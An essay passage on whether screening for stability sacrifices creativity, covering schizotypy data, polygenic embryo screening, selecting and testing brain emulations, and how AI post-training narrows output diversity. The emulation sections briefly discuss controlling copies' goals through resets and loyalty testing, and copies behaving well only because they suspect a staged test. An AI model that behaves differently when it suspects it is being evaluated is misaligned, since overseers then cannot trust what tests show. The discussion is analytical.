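Suppose creativity peaks at average liability and falls off equally on both sides, and that this curve explains 2 per cent of the variation in creativity, as much as positive schizotypy does. Rejecting the 5 per cent with the highest liability would then raise average creativity by about 0.02 standard deviations. Keeping only the 1 per cent with the lowest liability would lower it by 0.62, a larger drop than under any straight-line relationship in the table. Whether the relationship is straight or curved therefore matters little for a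 mild screen but a lot for a severe one. Researchers have hardly any data on people with extremely low liability, so nobody knows whether the curve keeps falling there.

Measurement error in questionnaires and creativity tests also makes the published correlations weaker than the links between the traits themselves. If error accounted for a fifth of the variation in schizotypy scores and three tenths in creativity scores, the correlation of 0.14 would correspond to a true one of about 0.19. An operator with a perfect measure of schizotypy would then lose 0.50 standard deviations of creativity instead of 0.37. A less accurate test of stability would remove less creativity, but only because it would also select people who are less stable.

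### The best of eight billion

An operator who needs only a few templates will want the most creative people who pass the screen, so the number who pass matters more than their average creativity.

Suppose the operator could measure creativity perfectly and test all eight billion people alive. If creativity follows a bell curve, the best of them should be about 6.4 standard deviations above average. A 1 per cent screen leaves 80 million people, and the best of those should be about 5.7 above. The operator loses about 0.7 standard deviations even if stability and creativity are unrelated (*r* = 0). He would lose about as much by accepting only templates born in the same three or four days of the year.

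With an *r* of 0.15, the best person who passes is about 5.2 standard deviations above average, so the total loss is 1.2. The smaller pool accounts for about 0.7 of this and the link with instability for the other 0.5. The two losses would be equal if *r* were about 0.23. But the link does reduce the odds that any one outstanding person passes. The most creative person alive would have a 1 in 100 chance if *r* were zero, and about 1 in 2,300 if it were 0.15.

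Hanson expects about a thousand templates. The next table shows how much lower, in standard deviations, the average creativity of the best thousand people is when they are chosen from those who pass the stability screen instead of from all eight billion. The last column uses the correlation for positive schizotypy.

| Who the operator considers | Loss if *r* = 0 | Loss if *r* = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
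| All but the least stable 5% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The more stable half | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| The most stable 10% | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| The most stable 1% | 0.91 | 1.30 |

An operator who rejects only the clearly unstable would lose almost no creativity. He therefore gets a better thousand if he first picks the most creative people and then drops the few too unstable to copy than if he first picks the most stable people and then looks for talent among them.

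These figures depend on the shape of the tail. Nobody can check that creativity follows a bell curve six standard deviations out, and output clearly doesn't. Under Lotka's law, which Simonton uses, the number of people who produce at least *n* works is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. The most prolific person in a pool would then produce about a hundred times as much as the most prolific person in a pool one hundredth the size. The law can't hold literally for billions of people, because the most prolific would have to write billions of papers. But if the best people are much further ahead than a bell curve allows, a narrow screen would remove far more than a loss of 0.7 standard deviations suggests. Simonton's paradox, in which illness becomes more common among the most productive creators, would also make *r* larger in the tail than in the population.

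The less accurately an operator measures creativity, the less he loses by choosing from a smaller pool. The usual tests of divergent thinking correlate at about 0.22 with creative achievement. If he relied on them, he would expect the top scorer among eight billion people to be only about 1.4 standard deviations above average in achievement (0.22 × 6.4), and shrinking the pool to 80 million would lower that by about 0.16. The link with instability would still lower it by roughly 0.37 if *r* were 0.14, because the screen lowers the average of everyone who passes, whether or not he can recognise talent among them. The smaller pool therefore lowers expected achievement more than the link does only if his measure correlates with creativity at about 0.5 or better.

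The pool could also be smaller than the whole world. If eight million people volunteered, a screen that passed 1 per cent of them would lower the very top by about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for the whole world, because the best of a smaller group is less extreme and the same proportional cut in numbers lowers the top level more.

### Embryo screening, the one existing practice

Some parents already choose embryos by their inherited risk of schizophrenia. Companies have sold this service, called polygenic embryo screening, since 2019.

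*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) describes how embryo screening works. A clinic fertilises the eggs outside the body, through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Five to seven days later, staff remove a few cells from the outer layer of each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA. Software reconstructs each embryo's genome, often using the parents' DNA, and calculates a polygenic score for each disease. The parents or their doctor then decide which embryo to transfer to the womb.

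In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) worked out what the parents might gain. They used the liability threshold model, in which many genetic and other influences add up to a person's liability, and anyone whose liability exceeds a threshold falls ill. If 1 per cent of people develop schizophrenia, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average liability.

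The score for schizophrenia explains about 8 per cent of the variation in liability. Siblings differ less than strangers do, so the variance of the score among a couple's embryos is only half its variance in the population, or 4 per cent, which gives a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest-scoring of five embryos should be about 1.16 of these standard deviations below the couple's average, so choosing it lowers the child's liability by 0.23 standard deviations of liability in the population. Most people who develop schizophrenia are only just over the threshold, so this small reduction can prevent many cases. Lencz and colleagues calculate that the risk falls by 52 per cent, from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

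They checked the model by pairing the genomes of about 900 people with schizophrenia and 1,600 without into imaginary couples and simulating their embryos. The risk fell by as much as 45 per cent. Excluding only embryos in the top 2 per cent for risk, as in the first reported case, achieved very little, because most people who fall ill don't have extreme scores. *Polygenic scores in psychiatric research and clinical practice* reports that people in the top 1 per cent have a lifetime risk of schizophrenia of only 4 to 6 per cent. An operator who rejected candidates on that basis would mostly reject people who would have stayed well.

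Capalbo and colleagues calculate that if screening cuts a risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent, 200 couples must screen their embryos to prevent one case. This is a best-case estimate, which assumes that each couple has five embryos that would all lead to a birth, though many have fewer, and that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers. Lencz and colleagues point out that scores for behavioural and cognitive traits often work less well between siblings, because they partly reflect the home that parents provide. The reduction in risk for each disease also shrinks if parents rank embryos on many diseases at once. In a study of sibling pairs that Capalbo and colleagues describe, choosing between two siblings by an overall health score that covered some 20 conditions, including schizophrenia, cut the risk of the typical disease by about 8 per cent.

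### Would it remove good traits too?

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's 2025 ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, warns that choosing embryos for one trait may inadvertently affect others that depend on the same genes, and may limit genetic diversity. The first concern has some basis for creativity, since Li and colleagues found that several of the genetic regions most strongly associated with creative jobs overlap with genes that earlier studies had tied to schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or neuroticism.

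The lowest-scoring of five embryos is about 0.82 standard deviations below the couple's average on the population's scale for the score. If the score correlates with creativity at *r* = 0.05, the correlated-response formula gives an expected fall in the child's creativity of 0.04 standard deviations, or about half a point on a test with a standard deviation of 15. If Iceland's odds ratio of 1.17 held between siblings, 1,000 screened children would include about 10 future members of an artists' society instead of 12, and about five cases of schizophrenia instead of ten. This probably overestimates the loss of artists, since part of the Icelandic link may come from family background, which all the embryos share.

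By the same calculation, Watson and colleagues' figures imply that choosing the embryo with the lowest bipolar risk would reduce a child's education by about six weeks, while choosing the one with the lowest schizophrenia-specific risk would add nearly as much. Both estimates are also upper limits, for the same reason.

Lencz and colleagues simulated how selecting embryos against one disease could raise the risk of another. If two diseases, each affecting 1 per cent of people, had a genetic correlation of −0.1, choosing the embryo with the lowest predicted risk of one from a set of five would raise the risk of the other by about 6 per cent. At −0.3, the strongest negative correlation they found between any two diseases, the increase would be 22 per cent. They note that negative correlations are uncommon and typically about −0.1.

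Supporters of selection reply that parents can choose on several traits together. *Embryo selection*, an online analysis, finds in a worked example that choosing on IQ, height, weight, diabetes, ADHD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia together beats choosing on IQ alone, even after allowing for genetic correlations. This is a good answer for those seven traits, but creativity isn't one of them, and the best polygenic scores for creative work explain so little of the variation that adding one would hardly protect it.

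A different reply is that low risk may have no drawbacks. Writing in the Evolution and Medicine Review, one author expects people with low polygenic scores to show no disadvantages. He hopes someone will test this soon and says that finding a disadvantage would be "profoundly important". The results for Icelandic artists suggest a very small one.

Herasight, an American company, sells a newer kind of test called NeuroRisk, which counts rare mutations that damage genes the developing brain relies on. According to Vesti.bg's *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“*, a Bulgarian report based on the *New York Post*, it costs $25,000 for one batch of embryos. A geneticist at the company and his wife had two viable embryos, which scored 88 and about 60 out of 100 for risk, and they chose the one with the lower score. The objection that selection would also remove linked good traits is weaker here, because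 if mutation load explains why such variants exist, removing them would lose no hidden benefit. But nobody has checked this, since the genetic studies of creative work covered only common variants.

### Where embryo screening stands in 2026

American parents can buy embryo screening because the United States does not regulate it. In May, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reported that parents could choose embryos by their predicted risks for thousands of diseases and their odds of having particular traits. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes a woman in her early thirties who paid about $10,000 to have Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, score her embryos. In Britain, the regulator permits embryo testing only for specific single-gene conditions, rearranged chromosomes and an abnormal number of chromosomes (Progress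 Educational Trust, *Polygenic scores and PGT-P*).

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics should not offer polygenic embryo screening as a service and should use it only in research under ethical supervision. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics takes the same position on clinical use in *Polygenic Risk Score Testing Embryo Selection*. The International Society of Psychiatric Genetics urged caution and more oversight in *Concerns About The Use of Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Lencz, Sabatello and Docherty, 2022). Herasight's co-founder Jonathan Anomaly replies that the critics are criticizing the wrong test, since NeuroRisk looks for rare mutations and does not add up thousands of small effects.

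Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects the practice to spread anyway because parents want desirable traits. He suggests that governments consider a ban, with a possible later exception for serious diseases that begin late in life. Schizophrenia might begin too early to qualify.

Capalbo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one leading company had screened embryos for a few hundred couples at most, and that only a few babies had been born. At one case avoided per 200 couples, that screening would prevent one or two cases of schizophrenia, too few to have a visible effect on the number of artists. The children won't reach the usual age of onset until the 2040s, so it will be a long time before there is evidence of any effect.

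## Choosing which human minds to copy: screening, saved states and testing of emulations

Parents who screen embryos can judge only by DNA, because an embryo hasn't done anything yet. An operator choosing whom to copy can look at an adult's whole life. Once he has an emulation, he can also start a hundred copies from the same saved state and see how each turns out, which no employer has ever been able to do.

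Nobody has emulated a human brain, so writers on this subject rely on argument, much of it from economics. The most detailed account is Hanson's *The Age of Em*. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent overall.

### Whom employers would copy

Hanson argues that an employer who can get another copy of the best tax lawyer for little more than the cost of the computer she runs on has no reason to hire the two-thousandth best. He therefore expects copies of about a thousand people to earn most of the wages, and competition to push those wages down to within about four times the cost of the hardware. He calls all the copies of one person a clan.

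In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson ranks typical emulated workers with today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects them to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, calm, married, religious and fond of early mornings, because people like that tend to be more productive. Selecting for calm people probably wouldn't reduce creativity, but selecting for conscientious ones might, since artists tend to be less conscientious than other people.

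A critique on Econlib (2016) points out that the book often argues by analogy, reasoning that because emulations are copies of people, they will typically behave as people typically do in the same situation. This is a weak basis for guessing the temperament of a thousand people picked from billions. Even if conscientious clerks outperform careless ones, the best theorist alive may not be conscientious.

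Hanson also expects employers to want workers whose productivity varies little, presumably because a team has to wait for whoever is having a bad week. But he expects them to want trainees whose productivity varies a lot, because they can copy whichever trainee turns out best. If an employer trains 100 copies of one person and their test scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the best copy should score about 113. With a standard deviation of 15, the best should score about 138. Hanson has varied training in mind, not unstable people. But a template whose copies each became obsessed with something different would serve the same purpose, and a screen that required predictable results from the start would reject her.

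Hanson expects new ideas to matter greatly in an emulation economy, but less than in ours, because that economy would grow mainly by adding computers and copies. Firms would care more about cost and less about novelty, but he expects their teams to have members of similar age with different sources of information and styles of thinking.

How much employers give up for such variety depends on how far ahead the best clan is. In his Overcoming Bias post *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimated that even under the strongest wage competition the best clan could take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day, a lead of about 3 per cent on a 70-hour week. He calls the figure an underestimate, partly because extreme abilities are more common than a bell curve implies. Even if the lead were 10 per cent, some employers would give that up for a worker who thinks differently from everyone else they can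 hire.

### Starting every job at her best

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that an operator could avoid an emulation's unproductive hours by saving her state at regular intervals and finding the moment when she was most productive. For each short job, the operator would start a copy from that moment and delete it when the job was done, freeing the hardware for the next copy. For a longer job, a copy would first learn whatever the job required, and the operator would then save its state and make the working copies from that. Because people spend much of their time tired, distracted, bored or asleep, Shulman thinks the method could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

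Hanson expects copies of this kind, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. An emulation makes them at the start of the working day, and they end or retire by the close of that day. He thinks they would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learned from the task would be lost.

The same routine can keep goals fixed, because every copy starts with the motives of the saved version. Shulman proposes putting test copies through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations, and studying the running software directly, until the operator has a clear picture of their loyalties. Working copies might still change their minds as their experiences differed, so each would agree beforehand to be deleted after a limited time. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says that if you feel a little different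 after a while, you can "reboot from disk". She adds that Big Brother could use this method to keep a person's goals the way he wants them.

A level mood, steady output and unchanging goals would come from the saving routine, not from the person. Someone whose moods swing over months stays level for an hour. An illness that takes weeks to develop has no time to appear in a copy that lasts a day, although the template is still prone to it. For short tasks, then, an operator has little reason to insist on a naturally steady template.

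In *Shulman On Superorgs*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that Shulman's plan could greatly reduce innovation if every copy came from one saved version and lasted only briefly. Copies that specialise get better at their own tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The version that is best on average could be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also doubted that copies could be made more loyal without drawbacks. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing further would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

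Losing agility sounds a lot like losing originality, but Hanson infers the loss from evolutionary reasoning, without data. The inference is strongest if an operator wants people more loyal than any who exist. With billions of candidates, the operator could instead look for someone who is already unusually loyal and agile. How rare such people are depends on the correlation between loyalty and agility, which none of these writers has estimated.

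### A good mood on file

Saved copies would also make a productive mood reusable. Parker's patient who wrote six school essays in three days while hypomanic could not have brought back the same state for the next six, but an operator with an emulation of her could. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so the operator would only have to wait for such a mood and then pick a copy saved during it.

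The writers and artists with treated mood disorders in Jamison's study remembered being most productive some months away from the peak of their mood, so the operator would want a saved state from the early rise. He could run 50 copies from that state to find out how long it stays useful. If the earliest reckless decision came after nine days, he could end every working copy after two days. A psychiatrist can't do this for a living patient, who has to go through whatever follows the high.

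It is unclear how much the operator would gain, because there is so little evidence that mania helps people produce ideas. But he could find out for any one person by giving the same problem to copies saved in an elated state and copies saved in an ordinary one. This would be a cleaner comparison than any psychologist has managed with living people.

Elation can also spoil judgement within an hour. A copy running at a thousand times human speed gets through a ten-hour day in 36 seconds, too fast for a person to step in. The method therefore suits work that somebody else checks before it is used, such as a poem or a proof, but is poorly suited to trading shares. The operator also needs a template who is capable of hypomania, and screening for a family history of bipolar disorder would exclude many such people.

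### Work that takes years

An operator can reset an emulation after an hour's task because the worker doesn't need to remember it afterwards, but writing a novel or developing a theory depends on what the person learned in previous months. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, and if she and Hanson are right that an emulated brain would be hard to rearrange, an operator can't transfer a year's understanding of a plot from one copy to a fresh one. If he saves the novelist at the end of the year to preserve her knowledge of the book, he also preserves her despair about writing it and whatever she has come to think about working for him.

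Notes from earlier copies help a little. A copy who lasts ten hours and spends two reading them has eight left for work, but if understanding the problem takes 300 hours, she will never understand it. Shulman proposes saving a new state once the learning is done. A mathematician could study for 300 hours, and then 100 copies of her could each spend ten hours on a different line of attack. The operator would continue from the most promising one, so she would never lose a month to a wrong turn. But each new saved state also contains every change of mood and opinion she went through while learning, so the longer she learns, the less the operator can rely on her still being the person he tested.

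The best of a hundred ideas from one person is likely to be worse than the best of a hundred ideas from a hundred people. Suppose three quarters of the variation in the quality of an idea comes from who has it and one quarter from luck, and the operator can't tell beforehand who will have the best one. If he runs 100 copies of one person, the best idea should be about 1.25 standard deviations above average. Ten copies each of ten people would give about 2.2, and one copy each of 100 people about 2.5. The three-quarters figure is invented, but over a wide range of values the first few extra people bring most of the benefit. An operator who had chosen people for calm could therefore recover a good deal of variety by adding a few who aren't calm.

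Hanson expects some jobs to take longer than a day. He suggests that very fast individuals or small teams might spend their whole subjective lives building one software system. At a thousand times human speed, a forty-year career takes about two weeks. Emulations who do such work can't rely on resets, so they have to stay well for subjective decades without them. Natural stability therefore matters most for long creative projects, which a narrow screen might damage.

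### Three screens compared

An operator who needs people like that could screen them by genes or family history, by personality traits, or by how their test copies behave, and each method would rule out different people.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 healthy 20-year-olds, 125 will go on to develop bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Five hundred of the group have a close relative with one of these disorders, and 50 of those 500 will fall ill themselves. A screen that rejects everyone with this family history would turn away 450 people who would have stayed well and still let through 75 of the 125 future patients. A perfect test on copies would reject only the 125.

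If creative work is 1.4 times as common among people with ill relatives, the family-history screen excludes about 7 per cent of creative workers, while the copy test excludes 1 or 2 per cent. In the registers, creative jobs are most clearly over-represented among patients' relatives who have no hospital diagnosis of their own, and the family-history screen excludes these people while the copy test keeps them.

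Of the three methods, only a trait questionnaire measures unusual beliefs and changeable moods directly, so it is the most likely to remove the thinking styles along with the risk. The argument against using one to select stable minds depends on whether those styles produce useful ideas. There is some evidence that they do, but it is weak.

| Screen | Whom it rejects | Where the argument against screening is weakest |
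|---|---|---|
| Genes or family history | People at raised risk, most of whom would stay well | The screen removes few of the people with the relevant thinking styles, because most of them have ordinary inherited risk |
| Personality traits | People with odd beliefs or changeable moods | The screen removes the styles, but they may add few useful ideas |
| Behaviour of test copies | People whose copies break down | The screen keeps healthy people who have the styles, unless the operator also demands steady output |

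On these figures the copy test is the obvious choice, but it can only be done after a scan that would probably destroy the candidate's brain. Unlike someone who fails a questionnaire and goes home, a candidate whose copies fail a behaviour test has already given up her body and exists only as an emulation that the operator doesn't want. While scans are very expensive, operators would probably apply the cheap screens first and strictly, rejecting some people whom the copy test might have cleared.

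However, records from a candidate's earlier life may be a poor guide to her emulation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift when someone leaves a biological body. They recommend testing memory, planning, language, social intelligence, creativity and other abilities straight after the upload. The tests are meant to check that the emulation matches the original, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should still be dyslexic. But an operator could also use them to choose between templates, and could measure originality and steadiness in the same copies instead of inferring one from the other. Linssen and Koene add that no agreed set of tests exists, and that passing even a thorough one would not prove that an emulation is faithful.

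People also know how to behave when they are being tested. Linssen and Koene note that testers can design questions to expose exaggeration and inconsistency. An operator can also give the same test to a fresh copy that has never seen it. Staged emergencies are less reliable. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. They would then suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happened, and be especially loyal in case it was one. A copy that turns down a bribe may only have guessed that the bribe was a test. The operator would probably learn more by observing a copy during an ordinary month of work.

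### Running a young mind forward

Hanson expects operators to prefer young templates after the first scans, but young people are harder to screen than people at the peak of their careers. A healthy 50-year-old has passed the ages at which bipolar disorder and schizophrenia usually begin, while a 20-year-old may have a high risk that her behaviour does not yet show. An operator might therefore let some copies of her grow older before putting others to work.

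An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through 20 years in about a week. Hanson says the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, so a fast run costs no more in total than a slow one. Testing 100 copies for 20 years each would use 2,000 years of computing at human speed. That would add 0.2 per cent to the bill of an operator who planned to run a million copies for a year each.

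If five of the 100 copies broke down, the operator would know roughly how likely this person is to fall ill. Psychiatrists can't find that out about anyone living, because each patient lives only once. Small risks would still be hard to detect. If each copy had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down, all 100 would stay well more than a third of the time, and the operator would need about 300 copies to reduce the chance of seeing no breakdowns to 5 per cent.

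Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, explain why healthy templates would still need this test. Mental functions are brain functions, human brains have a propensity for mental disorder, and an emulation reproduces all the brain's mental functions. An emulation of a perfectly healthy brain would therefore keep the propensity. This follows from the definition of an emulation, so avoiding the conclusion would require denying that faithful emulation is possible. But the argument applies to human brains in general, so it doesn't show whether one brain is at greater risk than another, which an operator needs to know.

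The two researchers also mention flaws in construction as a separate source of disorder. Linssen and Koene take up the idea and suggest that cheap, low-fidelity emulations might be prone to mental illness, or even to disorders that don't exist in nature. If a copy falls ill at 31, the cause could be the template's liability or a fault in the software. Comparing templates would help to separate the two. If copies of nearly everyone broke down after about eleven years, the operator should suspect the software. The test lives would also have to include setbacks, quarrels and bereavements, because staying well through 20 years of comfort would prove little.

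The results need not lead an operator to reject a mind. Hanson expects emulations to learn what lies ahead of them by watching older copies in the same jobs. Suppose every copy of one woman that broke down had first gone several weeks with too little rest. The operator could keep her as a template and forbid her copies to work at night. This would be closer to prevention than to selection, and it would keep her vulnerability to breakdown, with any talent that goes with it, among the templates.

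### What operators would owe to copies that fall ill

Running copies forward detects illness by letting some of them become ill. If an operator tested 10,000 candidates with 100 copies each, and one copy in 80 developed bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, the test would produce 12,500 ill copies. If emulations have experiences, as most of these writers assume or allow, those copies would suffer as people do.

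He could delete an ill copy and start again from an earlier state. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that emulations could have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", in which someone dies and comes back from a backup without her most recent memories. Shulman mentions the view that losing a copy made the night before is no worse than waking with no memory of an evening's drinking. That comparison suits a copy that lasted a day, but a test copy may have lived for 20 years and made friends. Philosophers disagree even about simpler cases. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies.

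Deleting a patient's emulation may also be wrong if it would be wrong to pull the plug on the living patient. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals, and BioEdge quotes him applying the same kind of reasoning to people. He fears that this could leave many emulated "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

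The resources needed would be manageable because, as Hanson points out, a patient run at a thousandth of human speed uses a thousandth as much. Pausing her would use even fewer resources. At the slower speed, a day of her distress would take nearly three years of outside time, in which researchers might find a treatment. Slowing or pausing her would help only if somebody was looking for a treatment, and the quickest way to look would be to experiment on more copies.

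Consent partly addresses this. A template could agree to the tests before her scan, and every copy would remember agreeing. But a copy who became psychotic at 31 could hardly renew that agreement. According to Live Science, some acts are unacceptable under current views on self-experimentation even if the volunteer wants them. Sandberg adds that views on unacceptable suffering and risk have changed over time. Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent repeated testing.

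An operator could reduce the harm by stopping each copy at the earliest warning signs, once a few copies had shown him what the signs were. He could also use fewer copies, but with ten instead of 100 he would miss a 5 per cent risk about 60 per cent of the time. More thorough testing for dangerous breakdowns causes more of them. Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a general form of this problem in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They argue that it would be extremely hard for developers to avoid creating minds that threaten humanity while also avoiding mistreating minds that merit moral consideration.

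### Competition could favour unstable minds

Shulman describes a pressure that could work against an operator's preference for stable minds. An operator could change the software of test copies to mimic drugs, brain surgery or altered genes. Shulman expects most of these experiments to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. The operator would delete the failures and copy the successes. With wages close to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let one group of emulations outbid the rest for computers. If some changes raised output but also raised the risk of insanity or altered people's values, competitors might have to adopt them or go out of business.

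Saved states make this trade-off more tempting. Suppose a change raises output by 10 per cent, and each breakdown loses a month's work before the operator notices and restores an earlier copy. The change increases total output as long as each copy breaks down less than about once a year. An ordinary employer could not run a firm whose staff became psychotic every other year, but this operator would still get about 5 per cent more output than without the change.

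Breakdowns would cost far more if they harmed customers. Hanson expects clans to share legal liability, so a clan would pay when one of its copies ruined a client. Linssen and Koene want clear liability for operators whose emulations suffer from defects or low fidelity. Rules like these would make instability more expensive. Shulman doubts that one country's rules would hold for long, because its economy would fall behind those of countries that allowed the riskier changes.

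This would not necessarily make emulations more creative. Operators would keep the changes that raise whatever output they can measure and sell, such as the speed of answering complaints, which need not involve new ideas. Emulations could end up with more psychiatric risk than people have today and no more originality. Where customers did pay for originality, though, competition would work against the loss that critics of screening fear. If unstable minds really produced better designs or songs, an operator who had screened them out would lose business to one who hadn't.

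Shulman advises shaping the character of the early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation before competition takes over, to keep their values close to human ones. But in those early years scans would cost the most, templates would be fewest and operators would have the least experience of testing copies, so they would have to choose mainly on family history, questionnaires and past achievements.

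## AI systems trained to be predictable: does steadiness narrow their ideas?

Nobody can yet choose whose brain to emulate, but companies already train AI systems to be predictable and run them for millions of users. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write answers, stories and computer code.

Almost none of the evidence about people applies to AI systems. A language model has no relatives, no inherited liability and no mood disorder that could appear at 20 and respond to lithium. If its answers become erratic, the cause lies in its training, its settings or the conversation so far. A model on a high randomness setting is a little like a person with weak filtering, since unlikely material gets through in both. But this is only an analogy, and correlations between schizotypy and creativity in people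 can't be used to predict what a model will write.

Steady output and steady character both have a clear meaning for a language model, and steady character is the closest a model comes to an even mood. Freedom from mental illness, one of the four meanings of "stable", has no clear sense for a model. Researchers can measure the steadiness of a model's output and character before and after a developer changes it, which gives a cleaner comparison than any in the human studies.

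### How developers make a model predictable

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one of them. Developers first train the model on ordinary text, which produces a base model. If a base model is given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

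Developers then train the model further to give useful answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, people or other models compare two answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward for answers that pass a test, such as reaching the right number. All three methods make unusual answers less likely and answers that resemble the approved ones more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building AI systems, attributes part of the narrowing to "typicality bias", the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Even if each rater only slightly prefers a familiar joke, thousands of comparisons can leave the model telling almost nothing but familiar jokes.

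This training also teaches the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, in nearly every conversation. Keeping to one character narrows the model's output, since a consultant and a sailor would describe the same storm differently.

The remaining control is temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice of each word. Suppose three words could come next, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the program uses those probabilities. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales, which gives about 66, 24 and 11 per cent. At 0, it always picks the most likely word.

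*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how narrow a model's choices are overall by its branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Small differences in this number compound, so ten steps lead to 1,024 different texts with two plausible options at each step, but only about six with 1.2. A later account of the same research, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reports that training sharply concentrates probability in the early part of an answer, so the first few words determine much of the rest. When a model also reasons step by step before answering, the concentration extends further into the text and the sampling settings make less difference.

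### What training removes, stage by stage

The clearest before-and-after study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), uses Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers published a copy from each stage of training. The researchers took 13 of these copies, each with about seven billion parameters, and had each copy answer every question in 15 sets of tasks 16 times. They then measured how much the 16 answers to each question differed in meaning.

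Olmo 3 has three lines of models, all trained from the same base model. "Think" was first trained on worked reasoning from two other models, and "Instruct" on a wider range of sources. Both then went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. "RL-Zero" went through reinforcement learning alone.

| Version | Variety of meaning kept, all tasks | Effective number of different stories in 16 | Stories judged better than the raw model's | Right on one try, school maths |
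|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 100% | 6.9 | – | 56% |
| RL-Zero | 93% | Almost unchanged | About 50% | 50–61% |
| Instruct | 34% | 2.6 | Over 97% | 80% |
| Think | 38% | 2.6 | Over 97% | 93% |

The fully trained models lost almost two thirds of their variety and became much more accurate. The trade-off is clearest in the stories. A reader who asks for 16 gets fewer than three distinct ones, but nearly every one was judged better than the raw model's. The judge, however, was another language model. If it favours familiar text, as the raters do, it would mark down a strange but good story, and the 97 per cent would overstate the gain.

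Think's stories became more varied in vocabulary as their meanings converged. Karouzos and colleagues' measure of vocabulary diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the spread of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who checked only for repeated phrases would conclude that training had made the model more inventive.

When the models lost variety depended partly on where their training examples came from. Think lost 62 per cent of the raw model's variety in the first stage, when it was trained to imitate two teacher models. Instruct started from that narrowed model. Training on broader material restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety, but preference tuning removed it again. So some of the narrowing can be reversed, at least temporarily. Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, to test whether the reasoning caused the loss. Accuracy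 fell by as much as 32 per cent, depending on the task, and variety did not return.

Part of the lost variety is just a drop in mistakes. There are many ways to get a sum wrong, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will also give fewer different answers. To separate this effect from real narrowing, the researchers measured variety among the correct answers alone. Real narrowing accounted for less than a tenth of the lost variety on one set of programming problems, between 57 and 64 per cent on the maths problems, and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions about format. The method needs answers that are plainly right or wrong, so it can't be applied to stories, where the question of narrowing matters most.

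### Asking a different model

An operator could regain variety by adding a few different templates. Someone who wants variety from AI might similarly consult several companies' models, but this may help less than they hope.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to 100 open questions that real users had asked, and scored how similar the answers were. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey", when asked for the motto of a social media page about wealth and self-help. Models from rival companies also shared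 some phrases in their product descriptions.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers, they found a large cluster comparing time to a river and a small one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics. Time turned out to be one of the least varied topics. Of 750 answers, 80.5 per cent used a river, but the others included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, and many minor images appeared only once or twice. (Much of this tail came from five models that often offered a menu of metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, 85 per cent chose the river.)

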